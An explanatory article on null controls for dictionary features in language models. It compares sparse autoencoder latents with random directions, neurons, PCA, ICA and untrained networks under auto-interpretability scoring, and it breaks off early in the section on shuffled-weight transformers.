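# Random and untrained baselines for dictionary features in neural networks

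## Dictionary features, interpretability scores and the need for a null control

Random and untrained baselines are control experiments in interpretability research, the branch of machine learning that studies what goes on inside neural networks. Researchers often break a network's internal activity into *dictionary features*, directions or hidden units that they propose as the basic elements of what the network represents. Many of these features look meaningful. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues extracted features from small language models, including one that responds to apostrophes and another that responds to legal terms and court cases. A baseline tests whether this apparent meaning depends on anything the network learned, by repeating the analysis with something random in place of something learned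 and comparing the results.

### Activation vectors and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the network then produces a list of numbers for each token, called the *activation vector*. It has 512 entries in Pythia-70M and 1,024 in Pythia-410M, the two small open models that Cunningham and colleagues mainly studied. We can treat a vector of 512 numbers as a point in a 512-dimensional space and measure how far the vector extends along a given direction in that space.

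The most obvious directions are the individual entries, which researchers call neurons, at least in layers that apply a function to each entry separately. In image classifiers, some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that this seems to be rare in large language models. Many neurons there are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, and no short description covers what they do.

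Superposition is one proposed reason. The proposal starts from the assumption that each feature of the input has its own direction, and that an activation vector is a weighted sum of these directions:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

Here h is the activation vector, fᵢ is the strength of feature i on the current token, and wᵢ is its direction. A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with m. If its features can overlap slightly, a network could therefore represent many more features than its layers have dimensions. These overlaps cause interference, because an active feature looks like a faint activation of every feature whose direction overlaps with its own. Sparse features, which are absent most of the time, rarely interfere, and a nonlinear step such as ReLU (which replaces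 negative numbers with zero) can filter out some of the remaining interference.

Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in very small networks. They trained a network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always active, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged as two pairs with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along each of its neighbours and at about −0.81 along the two directions further away. The ReLU discards the negative values, and a small negative offset can remove the 0.31 values.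 Both coordinates of such a layer are polysemantic, even though the features themselves are distinct.

It remains uncertain how far this carries over to large trained networks, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence that it does. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), defines superposition by two conditions: the feature directions overlap, and a single decoder can still read each feature's value to a given tolerance. A polysemantic neuron establishes neither. Rotating a set of orthogonal features away from the neuron axes makes every neuron a mixture of features, even though no two features overlap. Polysemantic neurons also appear in networks with more than enough neurons to give each feature its own. According to the survey, nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes to polysemanticity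 in a trained model. Superposition is therefore a working hypothesis, and a method designed to undo it will return a set of directions whether or not the layer has superposition.

### Sparse autoencoders

The most common such method is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a network with one hidden layer that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a few active hidden units at a time. In the notation of Shi and colleagues it computes

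z = σ(Uh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

The first line, the encoder, multiplies the activation vector h by a matrix U, adds a vector of offsets b, and applies a function σ, which is the ReLU in the original design. The result z holds one number for each hidden unit, or *latent*. The second line, the decoder, multiplies z by a matrix D and adds a constant vector c to give the reconstruction ĥ. There are many more latents than dimensions in h. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) used 64 latents per dimension, or 32,768 for a layer with 512 dimensions.

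Training adjusts U, b, D and c so as to make the following quantity small, on average, over a large collection of activation vectors:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation vector and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the absolute values of all the latents' activations, multiplied by a constant α. A larger α leaves fewer latents active and makes the copy worse. Training could lower the penalty without making the activations sparser, by shrinking every activation and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate, so the designers hold those vectors at length 1. Even then, the penalty favors activations that are somewhat too small.

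The TopK variant has no penalty. Its function σ keeps the k largest entries of Uh + b and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the number of active latents directly. Heap and colleagues set k to 32, so at most 32 of the 32,768 latents are active on any token. For both designs, researchers usually measure reconstruction quality by *explained variance*, the share of the variation in activation vectors that the reconstruction captures. It equals 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than the mean.

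Each latent has two vectors, and the difference between them matters for every control that follows. The *encoder vector* uᵢ is the latent's row in U. In a ReLU SAE, the latent fires when uᵢ · h + bᵢ > 0, where bᵢ is an offset. The *decoder vector* dᵢ is the latent's column in D. When the latent fires with strength zᵢ, it adds zᵢdᵢ to the reconstruction. Cunningham and colleagues forced the two vectors to be equal, partly to avoid ambiguity about which one was the feature's direction. Superposition is a reason to let them differ. Suppose two features have overlapping directions w₁ and w₂. The decoder must use w₁ itself to add the first feature back, but an encoder vector that responds to the first feature and ignores the second should be orthogonal to w₂, so it does not point along w₁.

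### Auto-interpretability scores

An SAE may have tens of thousands or even millions of latents, far too many for people to label by hand. Researchers therefore have a language model write the labels, and usually have one check them too. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a three-step procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. First, they run the SAE over 10 million tokens of text and record where each latent fires. Next, they take 40 snippets of 32 tokens in which a given latent is active, mark the tokens that activate it, and pass the snippets to Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model. Llama writes a short explanation, for example that the latent fires on words for going back to an earlier place or state. Finally, a model receives the explanation with new snippets and predicts where the latent fires. The accuracy of its predictions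 is the *auto-interpretability score*.

The choice of snippets affects what the score measures. Many studies show the explaining model only the texts on which a latent fires most strongly. Paulo and colleagues found that this produces concise explanations that fit the strongest activations but miss many of the weaker ones, while sampling from the whole range produces explanations that are sometimes too broad. A researcher who also scores the explanation on the strongest activations will not notice what it misses. Auto-interpretability scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

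There are several ways to run the last step. In *simulation*, which Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023 for single neurons, the scoring model predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and real activations, which is 1 for a perfect linear match and 0 for none. In *detection*, the model is given whole snippets and predicts whether the latent fires anywhere in each one. In *fuzzing*, certain tokens in each snippet are marked, and the model predicts whether they really activate the latent.

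These tests are sensitive to different mistakes. An explanation that names the right word but ignores its context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection. Detection does not penalise an explanation that picks out the right kind of passage without locating the token. Paulo and colleagues compared the tests with people's ratings of 81 explanations and found rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. The newer tests are also cheaper. With Llama 70B as the scorer, they put the cost of scoring 100,000 latents at $676 for fuzzing and $588 for detection, against $3,600 for the cheaper of two forms of simulation.

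Detection and fuzzing turn an explanation into a classifier that sorts examples into "fires" and "does not fire". The classifier's accuracy, the share of examples it sorts correctly, depends on the cut-off rating above which an answer counts as a yes. The *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the choice of cut-off. The curve plots the share of real cases that the classifier accepts against the share of false cases that it accepts, for every possible cut-off. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen real case gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting.

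An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose the explanation of a latent is "words for going back", and a scoring model predicts, on a scale from 0 to 10, how strongly the latent will fire on each of six tokens.

| Token, in its context | Real activation (invented) | Model's rating (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| "back" in "came back home" | 8 | 9 |
| "return" in "will return soon" | 6 | 7 |
| "retreat" in "forced to retreat" | 3 | 2 |
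| "return" in "a tax return" | 0 | 5 |
| "second" in "the second grade" | 0 | 1 |
| "pizza" in "a frozen pizza" | 0 | 0 |

The simulation score would be the correlation between the two columns of numbers, about 0.83. To compute the AUROC, we pair each of the three tokens on which the latent fires with each of the three on which it is silent, and count a pair as correct if the firing token has the higher rating. The ratings 9 and 7 are higher than all three silent tokens' ratings, which gives six correct pairs. The rating 2 is higher than 1 and 0 but lower than 5, which adds two. Eight correct pairs out of nine give an AUROC of 0.89. With a cut-off of 3, the model would misclassify "retreat" and "a tax return", so its accuracy would be only four in six.

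A latent may score low because it follows no clear pattern, or because the explaining model failed to describe the pattern. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, object to the usual scores on this ground and propose *intruder detection*, a test that skips the explanation. The judge sees five snippets, four that activate the latent and one that does not, and has to pick the odd one out, so guessing succeeds 20% of the time. On 56 latents, Claude Sonnet 3.5's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.85 with that of human judges. The sample is small and the human judges were Paulo and Belrose, but the agreement is higher than the figures above for scores based on explanations.

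With or without an explanation, all these tests score a latent only on where it fires and how strongly. After training, the decoder vectors affect neither, so replacing every decoder vector in an SAE would ruin its reconstructions but leave each latent's score unchanged. The tests also don't measure what the network does with a feature. Paulo and colleagues therefore add a separate *intervention score*, for which they change a feature's activation while the network generates text and check whether the explanation fits the change in the text.

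### The null control and its precedent

The calculation is the same whether the six activations in the table come from a trained network or one with random weights. An AUROC of 0.89 is well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, but a latent that reflects nothing learned in training could also score well above 0.5. Measuring what such a latent would score requires a *null control*, which is the same analysis run on something that lacks the learned structure in question.

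Researchers working on image classifiers faced this problem some years earlier. A saliency map highlights the pixels on which a classifier's decision is supposed to depend. There were many methods for producing these maps, and people tended to judge them by eye. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) put the methods through two tests. In the model parameter randomisation test, they replaced trained weights with random ones and compared the new maps with the originals. They did this either layer by layer from the output downwards until all the weights were random, or in one layer at a time. In the data randomisation test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

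Some methods passed, including the plain gradient, which measures how much a small change to each pixel would change the output. Its maps changed a great deal when the weights did. Maps from guided backpropagation, which computes the gradient but discards its negative parts along the way, stayed almost the same even when the whole network was randomised. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a trained model. A method that gives the same output for a network that has learned nothing cannot explain what the trained network learned. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of medical scans: if an explanation stays the same after someone reassigns the diagnoses at random, it does not explain the relation between a scan and its diagnosis.

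Integrated gradients sum the gradient over scaled versions of the picture. Their maps still showed the shape of a bird after several blocks of layers had random weights, but the rank correlation with the original map, with the signs of the values included, fell to zero almost as soon as the randomisation began. Anyone who judged by eye would have missed the change. This is a reason for caution about dictionary features too, since much of their appeal is that they look right.

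Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out a gap in the argument. Trained and random networks may give similar maps because the method ignores the network, or because the task is so simple that any network would give that map. In a picture of a handwritten digit on an empty background, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so a trained network will correctly highlight it, and so will a random network that passes on the shape of its input. To separate the two possibilities, they built tasks in which a trained network has to use a particular part of the picture. In one, half the digits were missing their lower half and the network had to identify them. In another, each picture joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. On these tasks, the maps from guided backpropagation did differ between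 trained and random networks. The evidence consists of example maps compared by eye, so it does not settle how good the method is, but it does show that a failed check may reflect the choice of test material. Both of the methods they compared passed on these tasks, which led Yona and Greenfeld to suspect that the check may be too weak to separate good methods from poor ones.

Heap and colleagues apply the same reasoning to SAEs, arguing that a sound measure of feature quality should separate what a network learned in training from what the data or architecture would produce anyway. The same objection applies too, because text has structure of its own and a random network may preserve it. Adebayo and colleagues themselves note that untrained networks can produce useful representations because of how their layers connect. If latents from a random network scored well, the score might be missing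 real differences between trained and random networks, or the latents might accurately describe something simple that random networks do with text.

The two cases also differ in a way that somewhat weakens the inference. A saliency check compares two maps of the same picture, pixel by pixel. An SAE trained on a random network has its own latents, none of which corresponds to a particular latent in the trained network's SAE, so one can compare only the distributions of scores. Equal averages would show that a high score is not enough to establish that a feature reflects learning, but not that the trained network's features are artefacts, because two sets of latents can have similar scores and still respond to quite different things.

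### Directions, dictionary parts and networks

So far, "random" has mostly meant random weights in the network. In work on dictionary features, it refers to three different experiments, and Shi and colleagues stress that how to interpret a control depends on which part is random and which part can still learn.

| Random part | What still comes from training | Question |
|---|---|---|
| The directions | The network | Do the chosen directions score better than arbitrary ones in the same activations? |
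| Encoder or decoder vectors of the SAE | The network and the rest of the SAE | How much does learning those vectors add to the score? |
| The weights of the network | The SAE | Does a high score require a trained network at all? |

To test random directions, a researcher draws a random vector, projects the trained network's activation vectors onto it, and treats the results as the activations of a feature, with negative values set to zero. Cunningham and colleagues compared their SAEs with such directions and with features found by older statistical methods. A random direction will overlap a little with many directions that the network uses. If it scored well, that would cast doubt on the scoring procedure, which would then be producing neat descriptions of arbitrary mixtures. A good score would not show what an untrained network contains, because the activations come from a trained one.

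A *frozen baseline* trains an SAE on the trained network but fixes the encoder or decoder vectors at random values, or holds them close to where they started. If the decoder is frozen, the latents can still learn when to fire, which is all that the scores in this section measure. If the encoder is frozen, each latent detects a random direction, and only its offset and its contribution to the reconstruction can adapt. As Shi and colleagues point out, these SAEs are not wholly random, because their offsets, thresholds and whichever matrix is not frozen are still trained. A high score for a frozen baseline limits how much of an ordinary SAE's score can be credited to its learned vectors, but it does not show whether the network had to be trained.

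Only random weights in the network itself address that last point, and there are two main ways to supply them. An *untrained network* has its initial weights, from before any training. The Pythia developers published these for their models. A *re-randomised network* is made from a trained one. Heap and colleagues replace each weight matrix with random draws that have the same mean and variance, which destroys the arrangement of the weights but keeps their overall scale. Training can change that scale a great deal, and the scale affects how activations grow from layer to layer, so the two kinds of network may behave differently. In one version, Heap and colleagues keep the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that represent each token at the network's input. That version still contains something learned, so its scores are not evidence about a completely untrained network.

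The answers to these questions can differ without contradiction. An SAE on a trained network might score far better than random directions, yet no better than an SAE trained on a network with random weights. This would happen if fitting a sparse dictionary extracted interpretable patterns from almost any activations derived from text. The margin over random directions would then be due to the SAE, and would give no reason to believe that the network had learned the features the SAE found.

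## Random directions, principal components and independent components in trained models

The simplest controls keep the trained network but replace the SAE with a set of directions chosen another way. Researchers score the projection v · h of each activation vector h onto a direction v as if it were a latent's activation. If these directions score as well as the SAE's, the score provides no evidence that training the SAE helped.

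### Four ways to choose the directions

To make a *random direction*, a researcher draws one number per dimension from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) and scales the resulting vector to length 1. In 512 dimensions, such a vector typically has a cosine of about 0.04 with any direction fixed in advance. A projection onto it therefore adds up many small, unrelated contributions, and such sums tend towards a Gaussian distribution. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) found that the projections were roughly Gaussian, using 32,768 random directions per layer in three small language models: GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base.

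The *neuron basis* uses the neurons themselves, so each v is 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else. Each layer of a language model contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which applies a nonlinear function to every entry separately, so there is reason to expect features to line up with single entries there. The *residual stream*, the running total that each layer reads from and adds its output to, has no such operation, but Cunningham and colleagues note that transformers still tend to store some information along its single entries. Researchers suspect that the limited numerical precision of Adam, a common training algorithm, causes this.

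The first component in *principal component analysis* (PCA) is the unit vector v that maximizes vᵀΣv, the variance of the activations along v, where Σ is their covariance matrix. Each later component has the greatest variance among the directions orthogonal to all earlier ones, until there are as many components as dimensions. Using these components as features assumes that meaningful directions have high variance and are orthogonal. Neither assumption suits the features that SAEs are meant to find. A feature with strength 1 on a share p of tokens and 0 on the rest has variance p(1 − p), which is about 0.001 if it appears on one token in a thousand. If the layer has superposition, it also has more features than dimensions, so they can't all be orthogonal.

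*Independent component analysis* (ICA) looks for directions whose projections are as far from Gaussian as possible. It first centers the data and then *whitens* them, which means rescaling them so that every direction has variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated. After that, variance no longer distinguishes one direction from another. The algorithm then searches for the rotation of the axes that makes the coordinates least Gaussian. The reasoning is that mixtures of independent sources look more Gaussian than the sources do, so the least Gaussian directions are the likeliest to be unmixed. One measure of the departure is *excess kurtosis*:

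κ = mean[(z − z̄)⁴] / (mean[(z − z̄)²])² − 3

Here z is the projection of an activation vector and z̄ is its average. A Gaussian has κ = 0. A feature that is on for 1% of tokens and off for the rest has κ of about 95, so ICA favors sparse features much as an SAE does. Unlike an SAE, ICA cannot return more components than the layer has dimensions.

### Neurons, and directions optimised for the score

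In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) obtained mostly poor simulation scores for single neurons. OpenAI's summary of the work, which has the same title, reports that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in the GPT-2 model they studied scored at least 0.8.

The project also used random directions, but as a starting point for optimisation. GPT-4 explains a random direction, another step predicts its activations from the explanation, and an optimiser rotates the direction so that its real activations better match the predictions. The cycle then repeats with a new explanation (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, *Automated Interpretability*). In layer 10, the optimised directions reached an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons.

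The procedure selected these optimised directions for a high score, so they are not a null control. They show that some directions in the layer are much easier to explain than its neurons, and that a search can find them from a random start without using sparsity or reconstruction. They do not show that the network uses those directions. The comparison also suggests that the neuron basis is a weak baseline, because a method can beat it by a wide margin and still score far below what is possible in the layer.

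### The 2023 comparisons on Pythia-70M

A 2023 pilot study ran the same test on SAE features and all four kinds of baseline. The researchers trained an SAE with 2,048 latents on activations from an early 2,048-neuron MLP layer of Pythia-70M. They scored between 40 and 150 features from each dictionary. GPT-4 explained each feature from five of the text fragments that activated it most strongly. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict the feature's activations on ten other fragments, five strongly activating and five random. The *top-and-random* score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations over all ten.

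The SAE features scored higher than every baseline. PCA and ICA scored no higher than the neurons. Roughly the first 30 of the 2,048 principal components tended to be highly interpretable, but the later ones were not noticeably better than neurons. A feature with an obvious meaning could still get a modest score. One SAE latent fired on £, € and $, but GPT-4 described it as responding to the dollar sign, and that explanation scored 0.38.

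Unlike a plain direction, an SAE latent also has a learned offset. This offset was almost always negative, so the latent stayed inactive until the projection exceeded a threshold. To test whether the threshold explained the SAE features' lead, the researchers removed the offsets, and the features still scored well above random directions and neurons. They also gave random directions and neurons a negative offset of proportionate size, followed by a ReLU, but this did not noticeably improve the top-and-random score.

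The results on the random fragments alone were less clear. The added threshold may have helped the baselines slightly, and the SAE features without their offsets could hardly predict anything. The learned direction therefore accounts for most of the lead on the mixed score, but an explanation can predict a latent's behavior on ordinary text only if the latent also has its threshold.

The same test gave a different result in the residual stream. At layer 2, the SAE features had a top-and-random score no higher than that of the neuron basis, which scored clearly above random directions. But the SAE features scored higher than every baseline on strongly activating fragments alone and on random fragments alone.

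The correlation explains how this can happen. Activations along some directions in the residual stream stay high throughout a passage, such as one made up mostly of numbers. An explanation like "numeric values, sequences, and lists" lets the simulator predict which fragments have high activations, but not which tokens within them have the highest.

| Fragment | Real activations (invented) | Predictions (invented) | Correlation |
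|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly activating | 9, 6, 8, 7 | 8, 8, 7, 7 | 0 |
| Random | 2, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Both together | all eight | all eight | 0.95 |

The predictions are worthless within each fragment, but pooling the fragments gives a nearly perfect score because almost all the variation is between the two fragments. A direction like this can score as high as an SAE latent with a more precise explanation. The passage-level signal may well be real, and an account of the network might need to include it, but the pooled score does not show that the explanation predicts activity token by token.

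The follow-up paper by Cunningham and colleagues extended the comparison to the other layers of the residual stream, with 150 features per method. In the early layers, the SAE features scored far above the neuron basis, random directions, PCA and ICA. The lead shrank with depth, and by layer 4 ICA scored as well as the SAE. In the last layer, the SAE had almost no advantage. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that SAEs may work less well in later layers, or that the score may not capture what later features do. A feature near the output may be easiest to describe by its effect on the next word, but the explaining model is not given that information.

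Cunningham and colleagues repeated the scoring on random fragments alone, which matters because of the problem with pooled fragments. All the scores fell substantially, but the SAE features stayed ahead, especially in the early layers. They regard this test as unfavorable to SAEs because ten fragments of 64 tokens give a rare feature few chances to fire.

The pilot found the entries of the residual stream more interpretable than random directions, but in the paper they were no more interpretable. It is unclear why the results differ, but the pilot scored few features, and its mixed score was the one that passage-level signals could most easily distort.

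SAEs trained with fewer latents than the layer has dimensions scored about as well as larger ones, so their lead over PCA and ICA does not depend on having more directions than those methods can provide. This also makes the scores limited evidence about superposition, because the smaller SAEs could not separate more features than the layer has dimensions.

### Editing the network instead of explaining it

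Explanation scores depend on a language model's skill at describing patterns. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this dependence in a second comparison with PCA. They used *activation patching*, which replaces part of the network's activity on one input with its activity on another to see how the output changes. The task was indirect object identification. For example, the model should complete "Alice and Bob went to the store, and Alice gave a snack to" with "Bob".

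The experiment pairs each sentence with a version that has a different name, such as "Vanessa" for "Bob". For a chosen set F of features, the researchers change each activation vector x of the original sentence to

x′ = x + Σ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ) fⱼ, summing over the features j in F

where cⱼ is the activation of feature j on the original sentence, c̄ⱼ is its activation on the altered one, and fⱼ is its direction. They then measure how far the model's predictions still are from its predictions on the altered sentence, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. A search procedure orders the features so that the most useful ones come first, and runs separately for each dictionary.

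At layer 11 of Pythia-410M, patching SAE features reached a given divergence with fewer patches and smaller changes to the activation vectors than patching principal components. A dictionary trained with the sparsity penalty set to zero did not have this advantage, so the benefit seems to come from sparsity rather than from training an autoencoder. However, sparser dictionaries reconstructed the activations less accurately, which left a larger divergence that no number of patches could remove. PCA does not have this limit, because all the principal components together can reproduce an activation vector exactly.

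This is better evidence than explanation scores that SAE directions matter to the network, because it measures a change in behavior. But it covers only one task with 50 test examples, and it compares SAE directions with PCA, which was not the strongest baseline on the interpretability scores.

### Firing rates, signs and the choice of components

If activations are centered, a random direction has a positive projection on about half of all tokens. An SAE latent is usually far sparser. With 32 of 32,768 latents active per token, as in the TopK design described earlier, the average latent fires on about one token in a thousand. Any difference in score could therefore reflect how often features fire rather than which way they point. An explanation of a sparse latent mainly has to identify when it fires, while an explanation of a dense direction has to account for varying values on about half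 of all tokens.

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether sparsity explained the gap in scores by making PCA and ICA sparse too. For each layer, they measured K, the average number of latents active per token in an SAE with as many latents as dimensions. They then let at most K principal or independent components be active on any token and set the rest to zero. This closed at most a small fraction of the gap, so sparsity alone does not explain why SAE features scored better in this model.

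The match is still approximate because it equalises the number of features active on a token but not how often each one fires. If K is small and features are selected by raw size, the principal components with the most variance will be selected on most tokens and the others will rarely fire. A closer match would pair every SAE latent with a baseline direction. If the latent fires on a share p of tokens, the researcher sets a threshold t that the baseline's projections exceed on the same share, and uses max(v · h − t, 0) as the baseline's activation. For a Gaussian projection and p = 0.001, the threshold is about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean. The researcher then explains and scores both the latent and the baseline in the same way. The pilot's negative offset was a rough version of this method, applied to random directions and neurons.

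The choice of which components to score also affects the result. The pilot took the first features in each dictionary. The order is arbitrary for an SAE or the neuron basis, but principal components are ordered by variance, and in the MLP layer about 30 of the first ones were highly interpretable. Those 30 would make up a fifth of the first 150 components, but only about two would appear in a random sample of 150 from all 2,048. Taking the first components therefore makes PCA look more interpretable than it would under random sampling, so the SAE's lead over PCA in that layer is, if anything, an underestimate. Random sampling is better for learning what a typical component is like, but starting with the first components is reasonable for testing whether PCA finds any good features.

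Another problem is that PCA and ICA determine each direction only up to its sign, so v and −v are equally valid, but the two sides can respond to different things. If a researcher sets negative values to zero, which side is kept depends on the software's arbitrary choice of sign. Liu and Han avoid this by splitting each component with score s into two features, max(s, 0) and max(−s, 0). This doubles the number of features and treats the two sides equally. Keeping only the side that performs better would favor the baseline, because each component would have two chances to do well and each SAE latent only one.

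One weakness of random directions is that activations vary much more along some directions than others. On average, each principal component contributes to the variance along a random direction in proportion to its share of the total variance, so a component with half the total variance also accounts for about half the variance along a typical random direction. A large set of random directions may therefore mostly repeat a few dominant signals. In the discussion of *Feature targeted LLC estimation distinguishes SAE features*, a post about another test of SAE features, one commenter called random directions a weak baseline for this reason and preferred linear combinations of SAE features, or directions towards other activations of the model.

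The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* measures how much the model's predictions change when researchers push an activation vector in a given direction. Pushes along the SAE's reconstruction errors had seemed to cause abnormally large changes, but they no longer did when compared with an improved baseline. This shows that an arbitrary random direction may be easy to beat. It does not overturn the scores above, because the experiment concerns perturbations rather than explanations.

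### Comparisons since 2025

The 2023 experiments used small models and early SAEs. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) repeated part of the comparison on a larger scale, as part of a benchmark with eight measures. Its PCA baseline fits principal components on 200 million activations and treats each component as a latent. The other two baselines were MLP neurons and the entries of the residual stream. All three were compared with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. GPT-4o-mini wrote an explanation of each feature and used it to predict which of 14 passages would activate the feature. The SAEs scored significantly higher than all three baselines.

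This extends the earlier result for neurons and PCA to larger models, but the two sets of features fire at very different rates. Because the baseline keeps every component, it reconstructs the activations perfectly, and nearly all its features are non-zero on every token. The judge must decide whether a feature fires anywhere in a passage, and ten of the 14 passages are random. Always answering "no" would be right on most of the random passages for a rare latent, while the question hardly makes sense for a component that is always active. Some of the margin may therefore come from the test format, and the top-K control of 2023 remains the better evidence that sparsity is not the whole explanation.

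Karvonen and colleagues also tested *sparse probing*, which selects the k features whose average activations differ most between texts with and without a labeled concept, and trains a simple classifier on them. The lead of SAEs over PCA grew substantially as k rose from 1 to 5, but baseline methods outperformed SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks.

Comparisons of reconstruction quality can separate two advantages that an SAE has over ordinary PCA: its learned directions and its ability to use different directions for different tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares TopK SAEs with two forms of PCA, each of which uses the first component plus 64 others per token. Fixed PCA always uses the next 64 components, while adaptive PCA uses the 64 with the largest squared values on each token. The table gives the fraction of variance left unexplained for six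 of the nine models. The last column, calculated from the unrounded figures, gives the share of the gap between fixed PCA and the SAE that adaptive PCA closes.

| Model | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | SAE | Gap closed by choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 57% |
| GPT-2 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 31% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 23% |
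| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 24% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 44% |

In Pythia-70M, more than half of the SAE's advantage over fixed PCA comes from choosing components separately for each token. This share falls steadily as the Pythia models get larger, to less than a quarter at 6.9 billion parameters, so the learned dictionary accounts for more of the advantage in larger models. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar split for two sets of vectors that represent locations on the Earth's surface, where choosing 16 components for each pixel closed 67% and 50% of the gap between fixed PCA and the SAE. These figures measure only reconstruction, and a dictionary that reconstructs activations well may not consist of directions that people can interpret.

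ICA has gained the most from later work. It was already the best of the baselines in 2023, although Cunningham and colleagues fitted it on only about 4 million residual-stream activations because it converged slowly. They gave PCA as much data as the SAEs, which trained on 5 to 50 million activations. Liu and Han argue that the software also put ICA at a disadvantage. The 2023 baseline used a standard implementation of FastICA, the usual ICA algorithm, which they found unreliable on language-model activations. On a million raw activation vectors per layer from GPT-2 Small, FastICA met its strict convergence test in only 2 of 12 layers.

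They made three changes to fix this. They scale every activation vector to length 1, which reduces the influence of a few extremely long ones. They accept a fit once 95% of its components have settled, and mark the rest as unstable. If a layer still fails, they halve the number of components and try again. The first two changes raised the number of accepted layers from 2 to 10. This makes the size of the SAE's lead over ICA uncertain, though it does not prove that the 2023 baseline had failed to converge in the layers where it lost.

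Liu and Han then had people examine 150 randomly chosen components, 50 from each of their three models. The annotators looked at the stronger side of each component, proposed a label, and tested it on new prompts, some that should activate the component and some that should not. They labeled 127 components with high confidence and 15 with lower confidence, and found 8 unclear. A second expert judged 121 of the 127 high-confidence labels supported and the other 6 partly supported. One component responded to the word "after", and another to the language of video games. The audit covers only ICA components, so it does not show how many random directions or SAE latents the same people would have labeled with confidence.

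On SAEBench's sparse probing test, ICA was competitive with public SAEs and consistently better than PCA. In a second test, researchers remove the features associated with one class of text and check whether only the classifier for that class becomes less accurate. On this test, ICA did better than public SAEs when they removed small to medium numbers of features. Many ICA components also point in nearly the same directions as SAE latents, but others have no close counterpart.

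A comparison outside language models gives a similar ranking. *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (2026) applies SAEs, PCA and ICA to vectors that summarise people's shopping and film-viewing histories, with the same average number of active features per person. ICA came closest to the SAE, tying with it on AUROC for life events but doing worse on the other tasks.

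Liu and Han's measurements also suggest why sparse directions tend to get good explanations, however they are found. The SAE decoder vectors they examined had much higher kurtosis than random directions, and the ICA components had higher kurtosis still. Components with higher kurtosis tended to need less preceding text to respond, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. A feature that depends on one word or a short phrase shows its trigger in every example, so a language model can describe it easily. Part of the SAE's advantage over random directions and PCA may therefore come from favoring such local features.

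The lead of SAEs over neurons and PCA has held up in larger models, though differences in firing rate make its exact size uncertain. Karvonen and colleagues did not test random directions, so the evidence for a lead over those comes from the 2023 experiments. The lead over ICA is much less certain. SAEBench's auto-interpretability comparison also left out ICA, and Liu and Han evaluated ICA by human inspection, probing and intervention. The 2023 experiments are therefore still the main direct comparison of ICA and SAEs on auto-interpretability scores, although they used less reliable software and a smaller sample for ICA.

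## Sparse autoencoders trained on untrained transformers

All the comparisons so far use activations from a trained network. To test whether a high score requires that training, researchers give the network random weights, train a new SAE on its activations, and score the latents in the usual way.

### A transformer with shuffled weights

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried this on a one-layer transformer. They trained ReLU SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from its 512 MLP neurons and focused on one SAE with 4,096 latents. They wanted to know whether its features came from the network or from the text. Patterns in the text can remain after the first part of a network, so an SAE could find them in the activations even if the network did nothing useful with them.

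The random network was made by shuffling the numbers within each weight matrix of the trained one. Shuffling keeps the same weight values, so any difference in the results must come from how training arranged them.

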